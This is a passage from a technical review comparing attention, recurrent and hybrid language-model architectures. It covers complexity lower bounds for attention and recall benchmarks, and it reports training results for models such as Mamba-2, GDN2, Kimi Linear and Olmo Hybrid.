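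A transformer can compensate by writing out the intermediate values. Ye and colleagues cite proofs that with chain of thought, a transformer of constant size can simulate any algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This takes extra tokens, but attention's weakness is still easier to repair than a recurrent model's, because writing more can't recover a detail that the recurrent model has lost. Developers have also been slow to adopt the wider range. Olmo Hybrid uses it, but Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear don't. Models that combine both kinds of layer can in principle track state and recall details.

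### Can any faster method match attention?

Theorists have separately studied whether any method much faster than quadratic can do what full attention does, even with a memory that grows. The best-known results imply that none can, but they depend on conjectures about the difficulty of other problems. In October 2026, one of those conjectures turned out to be false.

In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song asked when an algorithm can closely approximate softmax attention in less than quadratic time. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) summarises the answer for vectors whose dimension grows with $\log n$. If the entries of queries and keys stay well below $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can do it in almost linear time. If they can reach that order of magnitude, the problem takes essentially quadratic time, assuming the conjecture holds. This fits the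 power series behind linear attention, which needs only a few terms to approximate the exponential of a small score but many for a large one.

Huang and Chen also give an algorithm that, for vectors of fixed length $d$, computes softmax attention to any chosen accuracy in less than quadratic time. The time grows as $n^{2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 4$, the exponent is 4/3. With $d = 128$, a common size for real heads, it is 1.97, which at a million tokens would reduce the time by a factor of about 1.5 before counting the logarithmic factors. The algorithm also needs all the keys and values, so it cannot replace a fixed-size memory.

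#### Finding two documents with nothing in common

Alman and Yu (2024) made a broader claim in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, covering recurrent models, sparse attention and anything else that runs in less than quadratic time. One of their tasks is to find the two least similar documents among $n$. Each document is a vector of zeros and ones that records which words from a list it contains. If two documents share no listed words, their vectors have a dot product of zero, which means they are orthogonal.

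Finding the least similar pair therefore also solves the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether any orthogonal pair exists. Checking all pairs takes quadratic time, and the orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ time for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. If the conjecture is true, no model that runs in such a time can solve the document task for large $n$.

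A single attention head can detect an orthogonal pair. Alman and Yu scale the scores so that a pair sharing $s$ words gets weight $n^{-3s}$ before normalisation. An orthogonal pair, which shares no words, gets weight 1, and every other pair gets at most $n^{-3}$. An added empty document keeps the denominator from becoming tiny. If a document has an orthogonal partner, its output is at least $1/(n+1)$, and if no orthogonal pair exists, every output is below $n^{-1.5}$. With 10,000 documents, these bounds differ by a factor of about 100, and a small network after the attention head can distinguish the two cases.

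#### What the refutation of SETH changes

Many of these proofs assume the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which is about the satisfiability problem. Given a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_5$", the task is to find values for the $n$ variables that make every clause true. Trying all combinations takes about $2^n$ steps. SETH is the hypothesis that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a clause length $k$ at which no algorithm can solve the problem in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

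OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic did so independently in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For every fixed clause length, OpenAI's algorithm needs about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. A theorem of the form "if SETH holds, this task takes quadratic time" now leaves open whether the task takes quadratic time.

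A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for satisfiability, but the new algorithms for satisfiability don't give one for orthogonal vectors. The reduction splits a formula's $n$ variables into two halves, each with $N = 2^{n/2}$ possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each half, satisfy the whole formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. *puzzling evidence* (2015) shows that an algorithm for orthogonal vectors that takes $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps would therefore solve satisfiability in about $2^{n-\varepsilon n/2}$ steps.

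The orthogonal vectors conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. The results on attention fare as follows:

| Result | What it rests on | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Alman and Song: attention with large entries | Orthogonal vectors, by way of the proof | Still conditional |
| Alman and Yu: least similar documents | SETH or orthogonal vectors | Still conditional |
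| Alman and Yu: approximately most similar documents | SETH alone, as the theorem states it | Needs restating |
| Ye and colleagues: chained lookups | No conjecture | Unaffected |
| Counting argument | No conjecture | Unaffected |

The third result may need little repair, since Alman and Yu write that either conjecture supports their hardness results.

The remaining conjecture has lost some of its support, though. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another hypothesis, which implied that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard for vectors of moderate length. Within weeks, AI-assisted work had also overturned two other central conjectures of the field. The long failure to find a faster algorithm is therefore weaker evidence for the remaining conjecture than it was a year ago.

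Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length is still open. The reduction above also works for such formulas, so this version still supports the difficulty of orthogonal vectors when the vectors are long, but not when their length is proportional to $\log n$, as in Alman and Yu's theorem on least similar documents. The weaker hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues recommend as a general replacement doesn't help here, because a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors wouldn't contradict it. Chukhin proved near-quadratic bounds without any conjecture, but only for circuits of constant depth built from AND, OR and NOT gates.

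None of this changes what software can do today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries all combinations unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The lower bounds for attention are similarly remote from practice, because they concern the hardest inputs as $n$ grows without limit and don't establish the length at which a faster model has to fail.

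We can calculate a lower bound on the memory a recurrent model needs to detect disjoint documents in one pass by counting the possible inputs. Suppose each document contains 20 words from a list of 40, always including the first word on the list, so that no two documents are disjoint. There are about 69 billion such combinations. After the model has read a million different ones, suppose the next document contains the 20 words missing from some combination $w$. This document is disjoint from an earlier one only if $w$ was among the million. Since $w$ could be any combination, the state must record exactly which ones have appeared. That takes at least 16 million bits, nearly twice the capacity of the GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid.

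## Do purely recurrent models match transformers of the same size?

Purely recurrent models of up to 8 billion parameters match or slightly beat transformers on average loss and on most standard benchmarks. They are clearly worse at retrieving details from their input, and the gap is already large for inputs of 2,000 tokens.

### What a fair comparison requires

For a fair comparison, two models should have the same number of parameters and train on the same data, each with settings that suit it. A mismatch in any of these can easily outweigh the effect of the architecture. For example, Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter transformers on three public datasets with the same budget, and their average scores differed by up to 7 points. In the comparisons below, the average scores of recurrent models and transformers usually differ by less than 3 points.

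Changing only the learning rate can reverse which of two models has the lower loss. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, the ETH Zurich study, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet reached a loss of 2.085 at a learning rate of 0.00036, slightly worse than the 2.066 of a version with some attention layers. At 0.00015, the purely recurrent DeltaNet did better, with a loss of 2.063 compared with 2.109.

Comparisons among recurrent models should also hold the size of the state constant. Mamba-2, for example, has no feed-forward layers by default and twice as many recurrent layers. In the flash-linear-attention library, this gives it twice as much state as a Gated Linear Attention (GLA) model of similar size. A recurrent model's state can't be matched in this way to a transformer's cache, because the cache grows with each token.

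Finally, the training runs have to be large enough. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025), reports that noise often dominates results at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Many of the experiments that introduced GLA, Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and their successors were exactly this size.

### Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter models

The claim that recurrent models can match transformers became prominent with Mamba in 2023, but the early evidence came from models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) tested the claim at 8 billion parameters in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained Mamba, Mamba-2 and a transformer on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, then trained Mamba-2 and the transformer again on 3.5 trillion. They left Mamba out of the longer runs because it trained almost three times more slowly than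 Mamba-2.

All models used the same training settings, which smaller experiments had suggested would suit both recurrent models and transformers. The transformer had a different activation function and type of normalisation, so the recurrent layers weren't the only difference.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of five common-sense and science tests | MMLU with five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
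| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 67.9 | 46.3 |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 68.1 | 28.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 68.6 | 29.2 |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 68.1 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 70.6 | 48.7 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The usual prompt lists the answers after the letters A to D, and the model has to reply with a letter. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, the recurrent models did little better than guessing in this format. When Waleffe and colleagues showed only the question and measured the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer, Mamba scored 39.3%, the transformer 39.2% and Mamba-2 38.2%. The recurrent models had the knowledge but were poor at connecting the right answer with its letter. That requires using something stated earlier in the prompt, and longer training fixed most of the problem.

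#### The phone book

Longer training improved recall much less. In the phone book test, a model reads a list of names and numbers, sees two example questions with answers, and then must give one person's number. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences. Mamba and Mamba-2 started making mistakes at about 500 tokens. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 still couldn't answer reliably beyond 1,000 tokens.

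The wrong answers often had several digits in the right places, so the state evidently held some information about each entry. Waleffe and colleagues call this "fuzzy memory". It resembles the interference in linear attention.

Mamba-2 is far below the counting limit here. Its 56 layers together hold about 59 million numbers, or 940 million bits in 16-bit format, while 500 tokens from the models' vocabulary carry at most 9,000 bits. The models did better when the prompt named the person before the list, because they needed to keep only that person's number, but they still began to fail before 4,096 tokens.

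#### The hybrid

Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 full attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, averaging 55.8, against 53.2 for the transformer and 54.7 for pure Mamba-2. It looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of up to 5,500 tokens, somewhat longer than its training sequences. After further training on 128K-token sequences, it could look up numbers in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

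The hybrid's results on other long texts were mixed. After both models had trained further on 32K-token sequences, the hybrid averaged 69.9% on RULER and the transformer 56.5%. But on nine tests with natural documents, the transformer scored 45.6 and the hybrid 44.2, mainly because the hybrid did worse on questions that draw on several documents. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents confuse the recurrent layers, which process the documents before the question.

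They predicted that the hybrid would generate text almost eight times as fast as the transformer at long context lengths. Only part of that speedup comes from the recurrent layers, because the hybrid also has fewer KV heads in each attention layer (8, compared with the transformer's 32). Its cache is 32 times smaller than the transformer's, but would be only 8 times smaller if the transformer also had 8 KV heads per layer.

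### Allen-Zhu's 64 runs

The most thorough comparison so far is Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (2025). He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text (2 trillion for some of the smallest transformers). Sixteen are Llama-type transformers, and the other 48 use GLA, GDN or Mamba-2.

An 8-billion-parameter run costs about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu didn't repeat runs with different random seeds. Instead, he trained every model at its two or three best learning rates, which tuned each design and also checked whether a result held up in a second run. He compared the recurrent models with a strong transformer baseline. His plain 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's transformer of the same size, which was trained on the same data for the same number of tokens.

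He also gave all the recurrent models states of the same size and the same split of parameters between recurrent and feed-forward layers. To do this for Mamba-2, he replaced half of its recurrent layers with feed-forward ones, so his results apply to that variant. At 8 billion parameters, each model's state holds about 34 million numbers, as many as the Llama model's cache holds after 512 tokens.

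GLA and GDN changed too. Both multiply the layer's output by a gate that can take up a third of the layer's parameters. Allen-Zhu computed this gate through a bottleneck of 16 numbers and spent the saved parameters elsewhere in the layer. He calls the results GLA5 and GDN2. (GDN2 is unrelated to the similarly named Gated DeltaNet-2.)

#### Canon layers

Half of the models have Canon layers, which mix each token with the three before it:

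$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j\odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector for token $t$, and the weights $w_0$ to $w_3$ are learned separately for each channel. The full set applies this operation at four points in each layer, before and inside the attention (or recurrent) part and before and inside the feed-forward part. The full set increases the parameter count by less than 0.2%.

Canon layers do the same job as RWKV's token shift and the short convolution in Mamba. A transformer without Canon layers has to use attention even to pass information from one token to the next. The recurrent models in the study already had a short convolution at one of the four points, so they had less to gain from Canon layers.

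The table gives results for models with 8 billion parameters. The 13 benchmarks test knowledge and common sense. The passage questions come from the Just Read Twice test suite, in which the model must find answers in a supplied text of at most 2,048 tokens. For each test, the table shows the model's result at its best learning rate.

| Model | 13 benchmarks | With Canon | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | With Canon | Passage questions | With Canon |
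|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.9 | 67.7 | 9.60 | 9.19 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 9.36 | 9.32 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| GLA5 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 9.47 | 9.22 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| GDN2 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 9.38 | 9.20 | 61.3 | 62.1 |

Without Canon layers, all three recurrent models beat Llama on the benchmark average and on perplexity, but they have some local mixing and Llama has none. With Canon layers in every model, Llama has the lowest perplexity by a small margin, and GDN2's lead on the benchmarks shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.5. Some of the recurrent models' apparent advantage therefore comes from a small convolution that a transformer can also have.

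An 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer with Canon layers reached the plain model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens. This version also applies its position encoding to only a quarter of each attention head, so the reduction is the combined effect of both changes.

Canon layers also nearly eliminated the difference in performance between GLA5 and GDN2, which differ mainly in the delta rule. GDN2 led on the 13 benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.1 points without Canon layers, depending on model size, but with them the two were within 0.3 points at every size and their training losses were almost the same. Allen-Zhu concludes that the delta rule may do little more than make the last few tokens easier to retrieve. The evidence is good but incomplete, since GDN2 still led by about a point on MMLU at the two larger sizes.

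### Training loss in other studies

Two other studies that compare loss broadly support the finding that recurrent models and transformers are close. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, the 350-million-parameter transformer reached a loss of 2.413 with the AdamW optimiser and 2.349 with Muon. Purely recurrent models with DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention did better than the transformer with both optimisers, while those with GDN or Gated DeltaNet-2 did worse.

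The long GDN run with AdamW used a low learning rate, which may have worsened its result. That can't fully explain the gap, because GDN also trailed the transformer with Muon, for which transformers and recurrent models had about the same best learning rate. The study's larger models, with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, all use DeltaNet and have no transformer to compare with.

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, the xLSTM's lead over transformers held over a much wider range, from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and from 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. But that study compares models at equal compute rather than equal size, which favours recurrent models when training texts are long.

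### Five birth years

Allen-Zhu designed a recall test that is about as easy as possible. The model reads five sentences that each give a person's birth year, in a form common in ordinary text, and then has to complete a sentence about the first person. Only the amount of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences varies. The question is never about the last person, because the model could then copy the nearest year without matching the name. Guessing among the five years would score 20%.

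| Unrelated tokens | Recurrent models, 8B | Transformers, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | 94.9–98.2% | at least 99.5% |
| 2,000 | at most 68.2% | above 97% |
| 4,000 | at most 50.2% | 94.6% with Canon layers |

Without the extra text, every model does the task almost perfectly. With 500 unrelated tokens, the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models make only a few mistakes, but the weakest 1.3-billion-parameter recurrent model falls to 72.5%. With 2,000 tokens, no recurrent model scores above 73.3%.

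If anything, the training conditions favoured the recurrent models. The recurrent models at the two smaller sizes were trained on sequences of 16,384 and 12,288 tokens, while the transformers were trained on sequences of 4,096. The recurrent models at those sizes were also tried with one more learning rate than the transformers.

The delta rule gave no consistent advantage here either. With Canon layers and 2,000 unrelated tokens, GDN2 scored 47.9%, 54.9% and 68.2% from the smallest size to the largest, and GLA5 scored 48.3%, 71.4% and 66.6%. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so sampling error is about 1.5 points. The gap at 3 billion parameters is too large to be sampling error, but it could come from random variation between training runs.

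Transformers lose accuracy when the text is longer than their training sequences. With 5,000 unrelated tokens, the plain Llama models scored between 0% and 2.6%, and the versions with Canon layers scored between 26.7% and 70.2%. The best recurrent models beat plain Llama at that length because their accuracy declines more gradually.

Allen-Zhu also tried a slightly harder task. The model reads three people's birth years, then three statements that each pair one of them with a new person of the same age. It must then give one new person's birth year without writing out any steps. Almost every model scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 unrelated tokens to the input removed most of that advantage. Models of this size are therefore too weak at the task for it to show which architecture is better.

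### Why single-needle tests miss the gap

The same recurrent models score almost perfectly on the most popular recall test, RULER's single-needle test. The hidden fact in this test is an artificial sentence, such as a statement that the "special magic number" for some word is 7392041. With 500 tokens of text, every model in Allen-Zhu's study scored at least 99.4%. On the easiest version, his 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and GDN2 models scored 100% at 8,000 tokens, twice the length of their training sequences.

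Allen-Zhu attributes this to how much the needle stands out. A recurrent layer sets how strongly to write each token when the token arrives, before it has processed the question that follows. A sentence about magic numbers stands out in the middle of an essay, but a birth year in encyclopedia text looks like everything around it.

Nvidia's results suggest that recurrent models also find it much harder to keep several similar facts apart than to retain one conspicuous fact. On RULER's three single-needle tests at 4K tokens, the pure Mamba-2 model scored 100%, 98% and 83%, about as well as the transformer. In three other RULER tests, the text contains several equally artificial needles, and the model has to return one of them. Mamba-2 scored only 40%, 14% and 6% on these tests, compared with 99.5%, 94% and 58% for the transformer.

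### A failure of learning or of capacity?

Allen-Zhu attributes the failure to learning and doubts that the state is too small. Five name-year pairs need only a tiny part of a state of 34 million numbers, and accuracy improves from the smallest models to the largest, at least with 500 unrelated tokens. A transformer stores every token automatically, whereas a recurrent model has to learn to keep the relevant pairs in its state while it reads other text. In his runs, the recurrent models learned this far more slowly than transformers learned to look up the answer.

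This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on copying greatly improved a recurrent model's recall without enlarging its state. But learning and capacity are hard to separate. The heads of GLA5 and GDN2 have 128-dimensional keys, so a head that writes every token at full strength stores more pairs than it can keep apart long before it reaches 500 tokens. The five birth years fit only if the model has learned to write the other tokens weakly. With a larger state, writing could be less selective, so a larger state might help even if the models learned nothing new. The study can't rule this out because all of its recurrent models had states of the same relative size.

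Allen-Zhu leaves open whether better training data or much longer training, such as on 10 trillion tokens, would close the gap. Nvidia's phone book results give some reason to doubt it, because Mamba-2 still failed beyond 1,000 tokens after more than three times as much training. Allen-Zhu also notes that his test can't be used to tell whether a model fails to store a birth year or fails to read it back.

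### Why averages hide weak recall

Most standard benchmarks consist of short questions about knowledge that a model acquired in training. The answers come from the weights, and recurrent models are good at storing knowledge there. In Part 4.1 of his series, Allen-Zhu found that with Canon layers they stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers did. Two of his 8-billion-parameter models with Canon layers, trained at the same learning rate, had similar averages on the 13 benchmarks, 67.9 for GDN2 and 67.1 for Llama. But on the birth-year test with 2,000 unrelated tokens, GDN2 scored 68.2% and Llama scored 98.2%.

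Perplexity can also hide differences between models, because it averages over all tokens. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the losses of a transformer and a purely recurrent GDN model on different kinds of token. Each model had about a billion parameters, and both had trained on the same data. Averaged over all tokens, their losses were about the same, especially late in training. The recurrent model had lower loss on nouns, verbs and other content words that didn't continue a phrase from earlier in the text, but its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence.

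A loss that much higher means the model gave the correct token a probability 10% to 18% lower on average. If such tokens make up a tenth of a text and the recurrent model's loss on them is 0.15 higher, a loss 0.017 lower on all other tokens would make the two models' average losses equal.

Li and Merrill found the same tendency in Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter models. As repeated sequences grew from 1 to 16 tokens, pure Mamba-2 did worse relative to the transformer, but only by about 0.018. Both measurements are much easier than the phone-book test because they use ordinary text, in which the copied passage may be only a few sentences back and the surrounding words often help.

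A lower loss doesn't guarantee better recall, even within one design. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) measured how well models predict the second word of a rare pair that has already appeared in the text. Training on five times as many tokens lowered the overall loss of a 77-million-parameter model that used the paper's own form of attention, but the model's recall of such pairs got worse at every distance.

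## Does keeping a few attention layers close the gap?

Using full attention in about a quarter of the layers closes most of the gap in recall. In the largest controlled comparisons, these hybrid models also match or beat transformers on most other tests. However, their cache again grows with the text, though only a quarter as fast as a transformer's.

### The layout and its cost

Most hybrids alternate whole layers. In a 3:1 hybrid, one full attention layer follows every three recurrent layers. Only the attention layers store keys and values, so the cache is a quarter the size it would be if every layer used full attention. The cache still grows with every token, and so does the time needed to read it.

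The table shows what would happen if recurrent layers replaced 24 or all 32 of the attention layers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each time is the shortest possible for generating one token for one user on an H100, calculated from memory traffic alone.

| Tokens in the text | Cache, full attention | Cache, 3:1 hybrid | Time, full attention | Time, 3:1 hybrid | Time, all recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
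| 8K | 1 GiB | 0.25 GiB | 5.1 ms | 4.9 ms | 4.8 ms |
| 128K | 16 GiB | 4 GiB | 9.9 ms | 6.1 ms | 4.8 ms |
| 1M | 128 GiB | 32 GiB | 45.8 ms | 15.1 ms | 4.8 ms |

Between 8K and 1M tokens, the time per token rises ninefold with full attention, threefold in the hybrid, and not at all in the purely recurrent model. This hybrid can never be more than four times as fast as the original, however long the text. Its prefill is also still quadratic in the length of the text, though it makes a quarter as many comparisons.

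Hybrids can combine this saving with a smaller cache per layer. Kimi K3, for example, uses multi-head latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers, and its cache takes 27,648 bytes per token in 16-bit numbers, according to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026). The developers of the serving software SGLang calculate that the cache would take 105 KB per token if all 93 layers used that attention.

### How much attention is enough?

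*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares 72 models to find out how few attention layers a hybrid needs. Half have 340 million parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens, and half have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion. They use six recurrent designs, including RetNet, Gated Linear Attention (GLA), HGRN2 and Gated DeltaNet (GDN). The ratio of recurrent to attention layers ranges from 24:1 to 3:1, and some models have no attention layers.

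The ratio of recurrent to attention layers hardly affected general language ability, with most designs averaging 55–57% on six common-sense and word-prediction tests. It strongly affected recall, however. On RULER, the purely recurrent 1.3-billion-parameter models scored roughly 10–35%, and the transformer scored about 42%. Going from a ratio of 24:1 to 3:1 nearly doubled the hybrids' scores, and at 3:1 most designs scored close to or above the transformer.

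However, a hybrid's recall also depends on its recurrent layers. At their best ratios, the GDN and HGRN2 hybrids beat the transformer by 2 to 5 points on recall, while RetNet hybrids stayed near zero. The paper's explanation for the differences is less convincing. It attributes GLA's weaker recall to a purely additive update, but GLA has a decay factor for every key channel.

These tests used texts of at most 4,096 tokens, so they don't show which ratio is enough at 128K. Two later studies also varied the ratio, but they measured only average prediction quality. Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot tested small versions of their Kimi Linear model, which combines Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) with multi-head latent attention. Merrill and colleagues used GDN and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text. Lower is better in both columns.

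| Recurrent to attention layers | Cache relative to full attention | Validation perplexity, KDA | Bits per byte, GDN, 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 100% | 5.77 | 0.682 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 5.66 | 0.674 |
| 3:1 | 25% | 5.65 | 0.669 |
| 7:1 | 12.5% | 5.70 | 0.675 |
| 15:1 | 6.25% | 5.82 | – |
| All recurrent | 0% | – | 0.677 |

The 3:1 ratio is best in both columns, but only by a small margin. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the 1:1 and 3:1 ratios differ by 0.002 in loss, which is far too little to rank them. Merrill and colleagues' results are also quite noisy. At 600 million parameters, their 1:1 hybrid scored 0.787 and their 3:1 hybrid 0.754, but at the neighbouring sizes the two were within 0.007 of each other.

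The table supports a broad plateau in quality between ratios of 1:1 and 7:1. A 1:1 ratio doubles the cache for no clear gain, and the main argument against 7:1 is its weaker recall. The position of the attention layers matters even less than their number. Merrill and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter hybrid scored 0.669 with evenly spaced attention layers and 0.672 with most of them in the middle of the model.

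### Kimi Linear against full attention

The full-size Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Zhang and colleagues trained it alongside a model with full attention in every layer and a hybrid with GDN in place of KDA. They trained all three with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the models' reported scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on RULER.

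| Model | MMLU-Pro | RULER at 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| GDN hybrid | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| Kimi Linear | 51.0 | 84.3 |

The GDN hybrid performs about as well as a true full-attention model on both tests, even at 128K tokens, so replacing three quarters of the attention layers did no visible harm.

Kimi Linear's lead of 3 to 4 points over full attention seems to come from KDA, since the GDN hybrid doesn't share it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* provides some independent support, because switching its test models from GDN to KDA also raised the MMLU-Pro score by 5 points.

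Kimi Linear's attention layers have no position encoding. The model relies on its recurrent layers for word order, since their decay already distinguishes recent tokens from old ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version whose attention layers rotate queries and keys by position, as most transformers do. It did about as well on short texts but worse on long ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rotation makes the attention layers concentrate too much on nearby tokens, which the recurrent layers already handle.

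Zhang and colleagues report that the hybrid also outperformed full attention in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This matters because such training produces long chains of reasoning, which a hybrid generates with less computation.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues ran a similar comparison with open data and code. Their Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, and the earlier Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. Both were trained on about 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer tokens, and Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer.

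After this first stage, Olmo Hybrid led on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and on multiple-choice questions, but trailed on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering. After a second stage on selected data, it led in all five areas. This second comparison is less even, because Olmo Hybrid's second stage used a doubled batch size and merged the results of two runs.

The baseline also differs from the one in the Kimi Linear study. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention over 4,096 tokens, and GDN replaced those layers. The two models have the same share of full attention layers, so their caches grow at about the same rate on long texts. The experiment therefore tests whether recurrent layers work better than sliding-window layers when placed between full attention layers.

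On long texts they are. The RULER scores below were measured after a final training stage that extends the models to longer texts. Two ways of doing this are YaRN, which rescales the position-based rotations, and DroPE, which removes them. Removing them should suit a hybrid because its GDN layers also convey order.

| Model and method | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
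| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The headline result is the rise at 64K tokens from 70.9 for Olmo 3 to 85.0 for the hybrid. When both models use YaRN, the hybrid scores 6.0 points higher, and switching it to DroPE adds the remaining 8.1. The table has no DroPE result for Olmo 3, so only the 6.0 points clearly come from the change of layers.

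At 4K tokens, the hybrid scores 3 points below Olmo 3. Olmo 3's windows cover the whole text at that length, so all its layers work as full attention. The hybrid scores higher than Olmo 3 once the text is longer than the windows.

Later training gave mixed results. Merrill and colleagues fine-tuned both models with data developed for Olmo 3, first on long chains of reasoning, then on direct answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. The hybrid kept its lead on MMLU, with 73.6 against 69.1 at the end. But it scored lower on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 55.2 against 57.6 after the first step and 10.2 against 20.4 after the last.

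This doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' favourable results in reinforcement learning, but the training and software both differed. Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply under some serving settings, and storing the state in 32-bit numbers brought them back to a similar level even under one of those settings. Rounding errors in the state can build up from token to token, which doesn't happen with a cache. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes a separate risk, that fine-tuning on chains of thought can damage a hybrid's long-range recall.

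### Can a hybrid do more than either part?

Merrill and colleagues argue that hybrids are not only more efficient but can also solve problems that neither transformers nor recurrent models can solve alone. Their main example combines state tracking with recall. Suppose a program defines the list [0, 1, 1, 0] and two variables, $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. It then swaps the variables and reads the entry at position $a$, counting from zero. Because $a$ is now 1, the program reads position 1, which holds a 1. Without the swap, it would have read position 3, which holds a 0.

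In the general version, the list can have any length, and the program can swap five variables any number of times. A recurrent model fails if the list is long enough, and a transformer fails if there are enough swaps, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. A hybrid can solve the task with a single switch between layer types. It can track the swaps in its GDN layers and then look up the entry with attention, or look up all five entries first and then track how they move.

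Small models trained on this task behaved as predicted. With 128 list entries and 128 swaps, the hybrid was still almost perfect, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model had both become less accurate. The hybrid needed negative eigenvalues, which let a GDN layer swap entries of its state. Without them, its accuracy fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### From new abilities to lower loss

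Ordinary text rarely asks a model to follow 128 swaps, so it isn't obvious why this ability should help on MMLU. Merrill and colleagues first measured how loss falls with scale, using models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters and five amounts of data for each. They fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Because the exponent is small, this modest difference has a large effect. To make the last term equally small, the transformer needs $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$ times as many tokens.

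The full fit predicts a 1.7-fold token saving for 7-billion-parameter models. The Olmo Hybrid run saved 35% of the tokens on web text, or a factor of 1.5. The forecast of a 1.9-fold saving at 70 billion parameters is much less certain because it extrapolates from models no larger than about 1 billion.

To explain the saving, Merrill and colleagues treat language modelling as a huge collection of separate small tasks, some common and most rare. A model learns a task after seeing enough examples. If its design can't express the task exactly, it has to learn an approximation, which takes more examples. In the version of this theory that best fits their data,

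$$B \propto (1-\varepsilon)\,T^{\beta} + \varepsilon\,T'^{\beta}$$

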